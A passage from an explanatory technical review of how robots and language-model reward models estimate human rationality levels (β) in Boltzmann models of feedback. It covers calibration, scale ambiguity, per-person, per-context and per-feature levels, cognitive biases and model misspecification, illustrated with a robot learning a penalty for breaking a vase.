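Calibration assumes that people pursue the announced reward. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that this may be difficult in some settings, but cite a driving-simulator study in which a similar approach worked. In their own study, people were paid a flat $20 an hour, so they earned nothing extra by following the displayed reward closely.

Someone who dislikes breaking things may ignore the announced penalty. Say the designer announces 6, but the person acts on their own penalty of 10, with a true $\beta$ of 1. They take the 4-step detour 99.8% of the time. The designer thinks the detour is better by only 2 when the person feels it is better by 6, so calibration gives $\hat\beta=3$. The robot then watches the same person make the same kind of choice with no announced penalty, and it infers

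$$\hat w=4+\frac{1}{3}(10-4)=6.$$

The robot has learned the designer's number but nothing about the person's own view. Announcing a second penalty would reveal the problem. If the designer announced 12 and the person still acted on 10, the fitted level would be 0.75 instead of 3, a drop large enough to suggest that the person was not using the numbers at all.

Even people who do their best to follow the instructions may make different errors with a displayed reward than with their own preferences, because they have to do arithmetic instead of deciding how much they mind a broken vase. Calibration measures only the errors they make with the displayed reward, so it is probably most trustworthy for types of feedback in which the noise is mainly physical, such as demonstrations with awkward controls.

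### When nobody knows the reward

Ghosal and colleagues mention that a designer could skip the announced reward and fit $\beta$ to ordinary feedback, averaging over the rewards that the person might have:

$$P(\text{data}\mid\beta)=\sum_r P(r)\prod_i P(c_i\mid r,\beta,\mathcal{C}_i).$$

The estimates can depend heavily on the prior. If the prior allows only penalties of 6 and 1, and the robot sees the person take the 4-step detour 90% of the time, it infers a penalty of 6 and a $\beta$ of 1.1. If the prior allows only 14 and 1, it infers a penalty of 14 and a $\beta$ of 0.22. Both pairs of estimates fit the choices perfectly.

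The cause is the product of reward and rationality level in the Boltzmann formula. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, analyses it using Fisher information, which measures how sharply data distinguish nearby parameter values. For one comparison with a reward gap $\Delta$, in which the person picks the first option with probability $q$, the information about $\Delta$ and $\beta$ together is

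$$q(1-q)\begin{pmatrix}\beta^2 & \beta\Delta\\ \beta\Delta & \Delta^2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The determinant of this matrix is zero, so we cannot distinguish a small gap from a low rationality level, however many answers to the same question we collect. As Xing puts it, a comparison can be hard because the options are close in value or because the difference between them is hard to see.

The problem gets worse if every pair of options can have its own $\beta$ and people can favor one option for reasons unrelated to reward. Xing proves that any reward function can then explain any set of choice probabilities. More data or a larger model won't help, so the designer has to add an assumption or a different kind of measurement.

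### A fixed norm and anchor ratings

One option is to fix the overall size of the reward. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, do this for two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss and both choose noisily, with temperature $\tau$, the inverse of $\beta$. Their method regresses the log ratios of the players' action frequencies on the features of the game, which gives the reward weights divided by the temperature, $\theta/\tau$. If the designer assumes that $\theta$ has length 1, the length of this vector is $1/\tau$, which gives both $\tau$ and $\theta$. The method needs features varied enough to distinguish all the weights, and players who don't choose uniformly at random.

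If the assumed length of the reward vector is wrong, the estimated reward and temperature are off by the same factor, but the vector's direction is still right. In simulations, Virk and colleagues varied the assumed length from a tenth of the true length to ten times the true length, and the error in direction stayed low.

The direction of the weight vector is enough when the robot learns its whole reward. It is also enough for a penalty if the number of steps is one of the learned features, because the designer can divide the weight on the vase by the weight on steps. But if people only compare one harm with another, the vector's assumed length is just a guess at how many steps the harms are worth.

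Ratings against fixed standards can also supply a scale. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, model people's judgements of a language model's response with a normal distribution that has its own mean $r$ and standard deviation $s$. Here $s$ describes the noise, so a large $s$ corresponds to a low $\beta$. Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number leaves all the comparison probabilities unchanged, which is the same ambiguity again. So they add ratings with two fixed thresholds, $\tau_1<\tau_2$, for instance the borders between bad, normal and good. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the normal quantiles for the shares of ratings above each threshold, then

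$$s=\frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2},\qquad r=\tau_1+s\,z_1.$$

One threshold would give one equation for two unknowns. The method improved reward models on four datasets in which people or language-model judges disagreed. But Fang and colleagues generated the anchor ratings with other reward models and language-model judges, so their experiments don't show whether people can apply a threshold consistently.

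### Two detours of known length

A robot that learns a penalty usually has a better source of scale, because its designer already knows what a step costs. The choices have to involve at least two different trade-offs between steps and harm. Suppose people take a 4-step detour around the vase 90% of the time and an 8-step detour 60% of the time. The Boltzmann model sets the log odds of each detour equal to $\beta(w-d)$:

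$$\beta(w-4)=\ln\frac{0.9}{0.1}=2.20,\qquad \beta(w-8)=\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4}=0.41.$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes the penalty and leaves $4\beta=1.79$, so $\beta=0.45$. Putting this back into the first equation gives $w=4+2.20/0.45=8.9$.

A designer who fixes $\beta$ in advance gets two estimates of the penalty, one from each detour, and they usually disagree:

| Assumed $\beta$ | Penalty from the 4-step detour | Penalty from the 8-step detour |
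|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 15.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.45 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 6.2 | 8.4 |
| 2 | 5.1 | 8.2 |

At $\beta=1$, the first answer alone gives a penalty of 6.2, and a robot that used this estimate would refuse a 7-step detour that is well worth taking. Fitting both answers together at $\beta=1$ gives 8.1, which is closer to the true penalty. But the model then predicts that 98% of people take the 4-step detour, when only 90% do. A designer who sees a mismatch like this should suspect that the assumed $\beta$ is wrong.

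The method needs a fair amount of data. The standard errors for $\beta$ and the penalty are 0.10 and 0.6 with 100 choices about each detour, and 0.31 and 1.8 with ten. The equations also assume that people are equally reliable for both detour lengths, and we can test this by adding a third length. The fitted model predicts that 20% of people would take a 12-step detour, so if half did, the model would be wrong.

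People may also lean towards one route for reasons other than steps or vases, such as habit. Xing represents this by adding a constant $\eta$ to the log odds. In the two-detour calculation, $\eta$ cancels in the subtraction, so the estimate of $\beta$ doesn't change, but the estimated penalty becomes $w+\eta/\beta$. If $\eta$ were 0.5 towards the detour, the estimated penalty would be 1.1 steps too high. The designer can measure $\eta$ by offering the same detours in a room without a vase, where the log odds are $\eta-\beta d$.

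A detour of known length is in effect an anchor, because taking it amounts to rating the broken vase as worse than that many extra steps, here 4 or 8. With these thresholds and the values 90% and 60%, the formula of Fang and colleagues gives a penalty of 9.0, almost the same as the Boltzmann answer. The thresholds are already in the units the robot plans with, unlike a border between "normal" and "good".

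Response times might also help estimate rationality. Xing reanalysed 31,854 choices by 25 people who judged which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew the true gap between the bars in closeness to the target. A single choice carried almost no information about the size of this gap (0.0001 bits), while the response time carried 0.035 bits. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest. That is still little information per choice, and people may respond slowly for other reasons. But response times are easy to record and could help distinguish a close call from a careless answer.

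### Ratios between feedback types

Even when nothing fixes the overall scale, a robot can learn how reliable one type of feedback is relative to another, as long as both types depend on the same reward. Suppose a person choosing between the same two routes picks the detour 60% of the time when demonstrating and 90% of the time when comparing. The log odds are 0.41 and 2.20. Each equals a rationality level times the same unknown reward gap, so the gap cancels:

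$$\frac{\beta_{\text{comp}}}{\beta_{\text{demo}}}=\frac{2.20}{0.41}=5.4.$$

This ratio holds whatever the penalty is.

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, prove a general version for several annotators who compare trajectories. The proof requires that chains of comparisons link all the trajectories, and that all the annotators are linked by chains in which neighbours have judged at least one common pair of trajectories with unequal rewards. The data then determine the reward up to an additive constant and a scale factor $a$, and every $\beta$ up to division by the same $a$, so dividing one $\beta$ by another removes $a$. The proof is about annotators, but $a$ cancels in the same way for feedback types that use the Boltzmann model.

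The robot in the previous section had no such overlap, because it learned about the vase only from demonstrations and about the carpet only from comparisons. It could learn that the product of rationality level and penalty was 4 in each case, but not whether the two penalties were equal. If the person had also answered comparisons about the vase, the product for those comparisons would have been $2\times8=16$. The robot could then have correctly concluded that the rationality level was four times as high for comparisons as for demonstrations, and that the penalty was four times as high for the vase as for the carpet.

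A designer therefore doesn't need to calibrate every type of feedback. They can find $\beta$ for comparisons, using detours of known length, then use the ratios to calculate it for demonstrations and stops. This requires all the types to cover some of the same harms. Errors in the choice sets also make the ratios wrong, so a designer who lists the wrong alternatives for demonstrations will get the wrong $\beta$ for them.

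### A level for each person

People differ in reliability even when they give the same type of feedback. Xing fitted a logistic curve to each person's choices in the data on rotated bars. The slopes, which correspond to $\beta$, ranged from 0.45 to 2.70, a sixfold difference on one simple task. People may not vary in the same way when they judge what a robot should do.

The Boltzmann model can give each person $k$ their own $\beta_k$, and Hosseini and colleagues allow it to be negative. Someone with $\beta_k=-1$ picks the worse option as often as someone with $\beta_k=1$ picks the better one, perhaps because they have confused the two buttons. The robot can learn just as much from their answers by reversing them. Someone with $\beta_k=0$ answers at random, so the robot should ignore them.

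Negative levels create a new ambiguity. Reversing the signs of the reward and every $\beta_k$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the robot could mistake careful people for ones who answer in reverse. Hosseini and colleagues resolve this by majority. Their method starts with a reward of zero everywhere and equal trust in everyone, so the larger group determines which way the reward first moves. People who agree with that group then gain trust, and people who consistently disagree end up with a negative level.

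They tested this with four simulated annotators and 200 random seeds per mixture, and compared it with a version that started from a large random reward. The table shows how often each version learned a reward pointing in the right direction.

| Annotators | Starting from zero | Starting from a large random reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
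| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

So the method depends on a reliable majority. Also, if someone reverses their answers only some of the time, the method can't exploit those reversals and gives that person little weight instead.

In the vase example, the step cost could determine the sign of each person's $\beta_k$ without a vote among annotators. Someone who repeatedly picks the longer of two harmless routes probably has a negative $\beta_k$, and a few such questions would reveal this even if most annotators were answering in reverse. This assumes that everyone actually prefers shorter routes.

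### A level for each context

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that even one rationality level per person can be too coarse, because the same annotator may be reliable on some prompts and unreliable on others. Using a single level in such cases can produce a wrong ranking. Xing gives an example with three options, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 2, 1 and 0. B is obviously better than C, but A's advantages are hard to see, so people prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60%, and B to C 88%. The majority is right in every case, but a model with a single $\beta$ ranks B above A, because B's large majority over C gives it more votes in total.

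A designer can test whether one $\beta$ applies to every pair. If it does, the log odds of A over B plus those of B over C must equal the log odds of A over C. Here the sum is 0.4 + 2.0 = 2.4, but the log odds of A over C are 0.4. Xing applied a similar test to 15,001 human votes comparing 32 language models and found inconsistencies larger than expected by chance (p = 0.008). They were small and could have arisen because the votes pooled many people and prompts.

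When a level varies with context, the designer can model it as a function of whatever they know about the situation. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, use the annotator's background $x$:

$$\beta(x)=\psi_0(x)+\gamma^\top\psi(x).$$

The robot learns the weights $\gamma$ along with the reward. The designer has to fix the first term, $\psi_0$, in advance, because the scale ambiguity would return if $\gamma$ multiplied every term.

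They fitted this model to 42,306 comparisons built from the ratings that 1,500 annotators gave to language-model responses. Being somewhat familiar with language models raised the rationality level by 0.20 relative to the baseline group, and being aged 55 to 64 raised it by 0.28. Fluent English raised it by only 0.01. The confidence intervals are only about 0.01 wide, but they treat the comparisons as independent even though each annotator supplied 28 on average. The model also assumes everyone shares one reward function. A group whose values differ from the majority's will get a low rationality level even if its members answer carefully, so these coefficients probably mix noise with disagreement. A designer who used them to discount a group's answers could end up ignoring what that group wants.

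### A level for each feature

Someone who demonstrates a task may attend to some aspects of it and neglect others. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider a person who guides a robot arm with a cup of coffee. The person keeps the cup upright but forgets to keep it away from a laptop. They give each feature $k$ its own level:

$$P(\xi\mid\theta)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_k\beta_k\theta_k\Phi_k(\xi)\Big).$$

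Each feature now has its own ambiguity. If the cup passes the laptop at widely varying distances, the person may not care about the laptop ($\theta_k$ near 0) or may not have been paying attention to it ($\beta_k$ near 0). A known step cost can't resolve this, because someone can count steps carefully and still forget the laptop.

Merker and colleagues resolve it by having the robot ask the person for more demonstrations. The robot finds the features that vary more across demonstrations than they would if the person had been controlling them, names them, and requests new demonstrations that take them into account. The neglected features get a low $\beta_k$ in the first batch and a high one in the second, while the other features get a high $\beta_k$ in the first and a low one in the second. Both batches share the same reward weights. The researchers tuned the high and low values on simulated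 people, so the method assigns rationality levels instead of estimating them from the person's own behaviour.

A study with 12 people and a real robot arm tested the method. When the robot had named the neglected feature, learning from the new demonstrations with separate rationality levels raised the normalised reward by 0.021 on average. With a single level for all feedback, the same demonstrations lowered it by 0.017. Separate levels also helped when people gave demonstrations without being told which feature to attend to, and the conditions no longer differed significantly when they all used separate levels. Most of the measured gain therefore seems to come from the separate levels. The explanation matters mainly because it gives the robot a reason to believe that the person was attending to the named feature. The gains are small, and the robot always named the right feature in this study,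 which it wouldn't always do in practice.

Using more rationality levels leaves less data for estimating each one. By the earlier formula, estimating one $\beta$ to within 20% takes at least 57 well-chosen comparisons, so estimating separate levels for ten people would take at least 570. The extra data is easy to justify if people's levels differ sixfold, as they did with the rotated bars, but not if they differ by 10%. A designer can start with one level for each type of feedback and split it only where the estimates differ by more than their error.

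## Human errors that a rationality level cannot describe

A rationality level describes only random error. Someone with a positive level may make many mistakes but is still more likely to pick the better of two options. A systematic error pushes a person's choices in the same direction every time, so they can pick the worse option most of the time. More data averages out random error, but it makes the robot more confident in the conclusions a systematic error leads to.

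### A false belief about how the robot moves

Suppose a person demonstrates a route for a robot on a wet floor. They can take the detour, which adds 4 steps, or squeeze the robot past the vase on the short path. The robot skids into the vase 80% of the time, but the person believes the risk is 10%. They assign a penalty of 6 to hitting the vase, and their rationality level is 1. They expect an average penalty of 0.6 from squeezing past, so they choose it 97% of the time. The true average is 4.8, and if they knew the risk, they would choose it only 31% of the time.

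If the robot knows the true risk and assumes that the person does too, it learns a penalty of 0.75 from many such demonstrations. Changing the assumed level $\hat\beta$ doesn't solve the problem, because the learned penalty is

$$\hat w = 5-\frac{4.25}{\hat\beta},$$

which is below 5 at every positive level. If the penalty were above 5, the detour would be the better choice, and the Boltzmann model can't explain why the person usually avoids it.

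Comparisons of finished trajectories don't have this problem. The person sees that one trajectory breaks the vase and the other goes around it, and they pick the detour 88% of the time whatever they believe about the floor. Ghosal and colleagues use false beliefs about movement to explain why a bias can affect one feedback type but not another, since people have to predict how the robot will move when planning a demonstration but not when judging a completed one. They argue this without simulating it, and it probably doesn't hold for short clips, where people may have to predict what happens next.

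Calibration can reveal the false belief, but only if the designer announces the right reward. If the designer announces a penalty of 6, the best-fitting non-negative level for this person's demonstrations is 0, so the robot ignores them and relies on comparisons. If the designer announces a penalty of 1, squeezing past is the better choice, and the fitted level is 1.2. A robot using that level would learn a penalty of 1.5 instead of 6.

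### Three simulated biases

Ghosal and colleagues tested whether a fitted rationality level still helps when people are biased. They built each bias into simulated people's calculation of future reward, as *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) did. These people then chose noisily according to the distorted values, with $\beta=1$.

The first bias, short-sightedness, makes people discount later rewards too steeply. If each step counts half as much as the one before, a penalty of 6 at the fourth step feels like 0.75, and the extra steps at the end of the detour hardly matter. The person takes the detour about two-thirds of the time instead of 88%, about as often as an unbiased person with a rationality level just under 0.4.

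The second bias was attention to extremes, which at full strength makes a person care only about the highest reward at any moment of the trajectory. Both routes reach the goal, so the person ignores the vase and is indifferent between the routes. Someone preoccupied with the worst moment would instead give the vase too much weight, but the simulations don't cover that case.

The third was optimism, which makes good outcomes seem more likely than they are:

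$$\tilde P(s'\mid s,a)\propto P(s'\mid s,a)\,\exp(\tau\times\text{value of reaching } s').$$

A negative $\tau$ gives pessimism. On the wet floor, an optimist with $\tau=0.5$ puts the risk of a skid at 71% if the penalty for breaking the vase is 1, 17% if it is 6 and 3% if it is 10, so they expect average losses of 0.7, 1.0 and 0.3. Beyond a certain penalty, this person becomes more willing to risk the vase as they mind breaking it more. A Boltzmann model with a positive rationality level and the true risk can't produce this pattern.

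The researchers compared a robot that assumed $\hat\beta=1$, one that used a fitted $\hat\beta$, and one that knew the bias exactly. With demonstrations, fitting reduced regret for short-sighted people and for people who attended to extremes. It made no difference for optimists, and regret grew as $\tau$ moved away from zero. The robot that knew the bias often did much better than the one that used a fitted $\hat\beta$. Fitting also helped a lot with short-sighted comparisons, though even the robot that knew the bias recovered the reward only over a narrower range of discount rates. With short-sighted stops, the improvement was slight and not significant. In a simulated car on a three-lane road, fitting again helped with short-sightedness and attention to extremes.

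When the simulated people were both short-sighted and attentive to extremes, regret from demonstrations was 0.37 (standard error 0.12) with the default level, 0.11 (0.08) with the fitted level and 0.05 (0.10) with the true model of both biases. A regret of 0 is optimal and 1 is no better than random. These results don't show that the true model does better than the fitted level. The gap between the default and fitted levels is a little under two standard errors if the runs were independent.

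Fitting the rationality level helps partly because it avoids overestimating that level. Ghosal and colleagues repeated the experiment on short-sighted demonstrations with other default levels. A default of 0.5 brought the regret closer to that of the other two robots, and a default of 5 increased it.

### Two tests of whether fitting will work

To explain these differences, Ghosal and colleagues ran two tests on the simulated demonstrators, using exact choice probabilities instead of samples. The first test checked whether one level suits a biased person under every reward, which matters because a designer calibrates the level with one set of rewards and then uses it to learn another. They fitted $\beta$ separately for each candidate reward and measured the variance of the fitted values. The variance was low for short-sightedness and higher for optimism. No single level would suit the person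 on the wet floor, whose fitted level would be 0 under one reward and 1.2 under another.

The second test holds the true reward fixed and measures the KL divergence between the biased person's choices and those of a Boltzmann-rational person under each of the other candidate rewards. If every divergence is large, no Boltzmann model describes the behaviour. This happened with extreme optimism and pessimism ($\tau=\pm40$). If all the divergences are about the same, the robot can't tell the rewards apart, whether the fit is good or bad.

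Fitting a rationality level can fail even when variance and divergence are low. For extremely short-sighted people, with a discount factor of 0.1, both were close to zero, yet the fitted level did worse than the true model because every reward explained the behaviour about equally well. For attention to extremes, the variance was low throughout, and fitting worked best where the divergences were widely spread. The spread therefore seems more informative than the variance, but even with a wide spread, the best-fitting reward may be wrong. On the wet floor, for example, a penalty of 0.75 and a level of 1 reproduce the person's choices exactly.

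The second test requires a model of the bias, and a designer who has one would usually do better to use it for learning. The first test is more practical, because the designer can fit a rationality level to the calibration data for each announced reward and check whether the levels differ by more than their estimation errors.

### What a robot gains from knowing the bias

A robot that knows someone's bias may learn more from them than from a perfectly rational person. Chan and colleagues simulated eight departures from rationality, including Boltzmann noise, and gave the robot the exact model of each. In small random worlds with 30-step demonstrations, seven of the eight, at some strength, led to better inference than perfect rationality. The exception was a bias based on prospect theory, in which people feel losses more strongly than gains. Optimism led to the best inference, although in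 simulations by Ghosal and colleagues a fitted rationality level couldn't account for it.

Biased behaviour is more informative when it varies more with the reward. A perfectly rational person takes the 4-step detour whether the penalty is 6 or 20, so the robot can't infer which it is. In a driving simulation, drivers who planned 7 steps ahead merged between two cars whatever their preferred speed. Among drivers who planned only 3 or 5 steps ahead, those who cared most about speed went off the road to overtake. With four possible rewards, the robot could gain at most 1.386 nats (the natural-log unit of information). It gained 0.696 from drivers who planned 3 steps ahead, 0.562 from those who planned 5 and only 0.004 from those who planned 7.

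Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate. A designer who wants to learn a penalty for harm would have to collect these demonstrations in simulation, because informative ones could cause a lot of harm.

The wrong model can undo these gains. When the robot assumed Boltzmann noise with $\beta=10$ for biased people, its inferences could be worse than its prior. A fitted $\beta$ might not do so badly, because it could fall to 0, and the robot would then keep its prior. The robot usually did much better with an approximate model of the bias than with the Boltzmann model, whether it had the right type of bias but the wrong strength or mistook one form of short-sightedness for another.

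In practice, the robot does not know in advance which bias the person has. A person with a false belief about the floor and a penalty of 6 gives exactly the same demonstrations as a person with a true belief and a penalty of 0.75. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* cites a proof that choosing the simplest joint explanation of one data set isn't enough to recover both the reward and the behavioural model. The designer needs outside evidence, such as the person's own estimate of how often the robot will skid.

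*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) offers a model that doesn't require the designer to specify the bias. It assumes a person draws a whole policy at random, with better policies more likely, instead of making a separate noisy choice at each step. The model can therefore represent someone who repeats the same mistake, and the robot can adapt to that mistake within a short episode. It predicted people's behaviour better than the Boltzmann model did, but the paper leaves its use in reward learning to future work.

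### How much a small modelling error can matter

No model of a person will be exact, so designers need to know whether a small error in the model can cause a large error in the reward. Hong and colleagues prove that in the worst case it can, even when every observed action is the one the person was most likely to take. Their more reassuring bound requires *strong log-concavity*, meaning that the log probability of each action, as a function of the reward weights, curves downwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount $c$.

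Roughly, this means if raising a weight makes an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. The optimist on the wet floor breaks this condition, because they become less willing to squeeze past the vase as the penalty rises to about 3.5, then more willing as it rises further. Hong and colleagues give their own counterexample, a 3-by-3 grid in which moving up is the best action when the reward parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6.

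Even the ordinary vase formula meets the condition only over a limited range of penalties. The curve flattens as the choice becomes nearly certain, so if the penalty could be as high as 20, $c$ is about one ten-millionth at $\beta=1$. The bound on the squared error is $2/c$ times the divergence between the assumed and true models, so a $c$ this small makes the bound too loose to be useful. The designer can keep $c$ larger by asking about detours whose length is close to the penalty.

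Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence itself when people misjudge movement probabilities or discount the future too steeply. Both bounds are proportional to the size of the person's error, but they are loose too. With the settings from their grid worlds, the first bound is 75,000 times the error in those probabilities.

Their experimental results are more encouraging than these numbers. In three grid worlds and three versions of *Lunar Lander*, a game in which players steer a spacecraft onto a landing pad, small errors in the model led to small errors in the reward. The researchers also recorded ten people playing *Lunar Lander*, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways, and trained a policy to imitate them. The robot's estimate of where the players wanted to land improved as the researchers moved its model of them from near-optimal play towards this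 policy. But the robot had only one number to learn, and the imitation policy pooled all ten people.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity* criticises this analysis for assuming that a single reward fits the data best and for leaving log-concavity mostly unexamined. It also objects to measuring error by the squared distance between rewards, because doubling a reward can produce a large distance without changing which plans are best. This objection matters less for a penalty, since doubling a penalty can change the robot's route. The paper instead uses a distance that is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way, and finds that very mild errors in the model can still cause very large errors in the reward.

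The two papers are compatible because one describes possible errors and the other mostly describes errors observed in a few simple tasks. A designer can't treat a close match to human behaviour as a guarantee, but improving the match is still worthwhile.

### The case against a standard human model

*Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (Lindner and El-Assady, 2022) argues that feedback is personal, contextual and dynamic, so no universal model can describe it. An expert may give near-optimal demonstrations where a novice can't, but with the right interface the novice may still judge the results well. A doctor may assess an AI system's advice more carefully than someone using a phone assistant. People also learn, tire and lose motivation during a session, but most models of them stay fixed. Lindner and El-Assady note that even a benchmark designed to simulate irrational feedback wasn't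 based on data from real people.

Their position paper offers research questions instead of a replacement model. It also concedes that researchers use simple models because they make learning tractable, and that realistic ones will probably make it harder. The Boltzmann model can handle some of the variation the paper describes, because a designer can fit separate rationality levels for different people and contexts and refit them as people tire, but separate levels wouldn't account for a false belief that everyone shares.

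### A low level as a warning of missing features

A low fitted level can also mean that the robot's reward leaves out something the person cares about. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), the robot infers $\beta$ together with the reward weights $\theta$, whose length is fixed at 1 so that levels are comparable. If the most probable $\beta$ is below a threshold for every candidate $\theta$, none of the robot's rewards explains the input well. The robot can then stop and ask, or discard the input and carry on.

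One experiment used a robot arm that carries a cup and can learn weights for efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop. After a perfect demonstration of keeping the cup near the table, the robot found the right weights and a high $\beta$. A real person's noisier demonstration led to the same weights with a lower $\beta$. When the demonstration kept the cup away from the person's body, which wasn't one of the robot's features, the posterior spread almost evenly over all the weights at the lowest values of $\beta$.

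For pushes, Bobu and colleagues use a faster estimate. They compare the person's push $u$ with the smallest push $u^*$ that would have changed the robot's features by the same amount:

$$\hat\beta=\frac{k}{2\lambda\,(\lVert u\rVert^2-\lVert u^*\rVert^2)}.$$

Here $k$ is the number of dimensions of the push and $\lambda$ is the penalty on the person's effort. Pushing the arm straight down brings the cup closer to the table efficiently, so it gives a high $\hat\beta$. A mostly sideways push that happens to lower the cup gives a low $\hat\beta$, which suggests that the person wanted something else. In one example, a person pushed the arm to keep the cup upright, but the robot could only learn about distance from the table. With a fixed $\beta$, the robot learned a spurious weight and its motion began to oscillate, but it mostly ignored the pushes when $\beta$ was estimated.

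A low rationality level could also just mean that the person is clumsy, so the designer needs to compare it with the person's level in other situations. Suppose the robot's reward counts steps but not vases. In rooms without a vase, a person at $\beta=1$ chooses the short path over a detour that is 4 steps longer 98% of the time. In rooms with a vase, they take the detour 88% of the time, and the best-fitting non-negative level drops to 0. Since the person is reliable in the other rooms, the drop suggests that the reward leaves out something in the rooms with a vase.

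The opposite error, mistaking a missing feature for slight noise, is harder to catch. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot can make it when one of its existing rewards explains the input fairly well, and that this becomes more likely as the robot considers more rewards. A person's false beliefs can escape the check in the same way. The demonstrations on the wet floor fit a penalty of 0.75 at a rationality level of 1, which is high enough that the robot would not flag them.

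### Lowering the level for comparisons that look biased

If a bias affects some answers and not others, the robot can trust the affected ones less. Horter and colleagues do this for comparisons used to train language models. A separate language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability $D_i$ that the chosen answer in comparison $i$ reflects a cognitive bias. The comparison then gets its own level:

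$$\beta_i=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-k(t-D_i))}.$$

The level falls to one half at the threshold $t$, and $k$ determines how sharply it falls. In the larger of their two experiments, $t=0.4$ and $k=30$, so the level is 0.95 at $D_i=0.3$ and 0.05 at $D_i=0.5$. The method therefore has nearly the same effect as deleting the comparisons above the threshold.

A single rationality level $\beta$, shared by all the choices, can't correct for a bias that most people have. If three people prefer the biased answer to a question and one prefers the correct answer, the best-fitting reward for the correct answer is lower by $\ln(3)/\beta$. Changing $\beta$ only changes the size of this gap, so the biased answer still gets the higher reward. With separate levels, the correct answer gets the higher reward if the level for the correct choice is more than three times the level for the biased ones.

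Horter and colleagues tested this on about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases. They simulated human preferences by labelling the biased answer as preferred in a set proportion of cases, then trained a reward model and used it to fine-tune a language model. The table shows how often the resulting models chose the correct answer.

| Biased labels per correct label | Fixed $\beta=1$ | Separate $\beta_i$ |
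|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The model scored 42.4% before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning with separate levels improved it even when most labels were wrong. With three biased labels for every correct one, other fixed levels and random levels did about as badly as $\beta=1$. The method did not significantly change the model's score on a separate test of truthfulness.

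The judge has to assess the answer, not just the question, because a rationality level based on the question alone is lowered as much for people who avoided the bias as for those who showed it. In a smaller experiment, lowering the level for every comparison on a question likely to provoke bias gave 9.4% correct answers, about the same as a fixed level, while judging only the chosen answer gave 54.6%.

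The gains also depend on how well the judge recognises each bias. Compared with the fixed level, the share of correct answers rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases the judge identified with more than 85% accuracy, but by at most one point for the four it identified with less than 55% accuracy. The judge also needed 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct cases where it consistently got the direction wrong.

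These questions had correct answers, and the researchers generated the biased labels themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works on real people's preferences. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism in letting a language model overrule what people say they want. The risk is greater for a penalty, because there may be no correct answer to how much someone should mind a broken vase. A judge could mistake a strong attachment to the vase for loss aversion and remove the preference the robot is supposed to learn. A designer could reduce this risk by lowering the level only for checkable errors of fact, such as a wrong belief about how often the robot skids.

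## Combining several kinds of feedback in one penalty

A comparison, a demonstration and a stop can all be evidence about the same penalty, even though each has its own likelihood. If the signals are independent once the reward is known, the probability of seeing all of them is the product of their separate probabilities. Jeon and colleagues write this as

$$P(c_1,\dots,c_n\mid r)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\exp\big(\beta_i\,r(\psi_i(c_i))\big)}{\sum_{c\in\mathcal{C}_i}\exp\big(\beta_i\,r(\psi_i(c))\big)}.$$

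Each factor has its own choice set $\mathcal{C}_i$, grounding $\psi_i$ and rationality level $\beta_i$, and the factors share only the reward. To learn a penalty, the designer sets the reward in every factor to the task reward minus the same unknown penalty. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior as before, and the order of the signals does not affect it.

### Three signals about one vase

Suppose the robot considers penalties of 0, 5 and 10 equally likely, and a detour adds 4 steps. It receives three signals from the same person:

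- In a comparison, they prefer the detour. Their level for comparisons is 2.
- In a demonstration, they steer the robot along the short path and break the vase. Their level for demonstrations is 0.2.
- While watching the robot on the short path, they stop it just before the vase. Their level for stops is 1. Halting costs 6, because the robot never reaches its goal, and carrying on costs the penalty $w$.

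The log odds of the three choices are $2(w-4)$, $0.2(4-w)$ and $w-6$, which gives these probabilities:

| Penalty | Comparison | Demonstration | Stop | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0003 | 0.69 | 0.002 | 0.0000006 | 0% |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.107 | 32% |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.98 | 0.227 | 68% |

The comparison nearly rules out a penalty of 0. The stop favours 10 over 5 by 3.7 to 1. The demonstration favours 5 over 10 by only 1.9 to 1, because someone this clumsy often breaks a vase they care about.

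A robot that uses one level for all three signals reaches a different conclusion:

| Rationality levels | $w=0$ | $w=5$ | $w=10$ | Mean penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate (2, 0.2 and 1) | 0% | 32% | 68% | 8.4 |
| 0.2 for all | 17% | 39% | 43% | 6.3 |
| 1 for all | 0.1% | 96% | 4% | 5.2 |
| 2 for all | 0% | 100% | 0% | 5.0 |

At a shared rationality level of 1, the demonstration favours a penalty of 5 over 10 by 109 to 1 and outweighs all the other feedback. A penalty of 10 would make the demonstration a mistake of size 6, while a penalty of 5 would make the demonstration and the stop both mistakes of size 1. The model assigns a much higher probability to two small mistakes than to one large one, so it infers a penalty that the person may never have had in mind.

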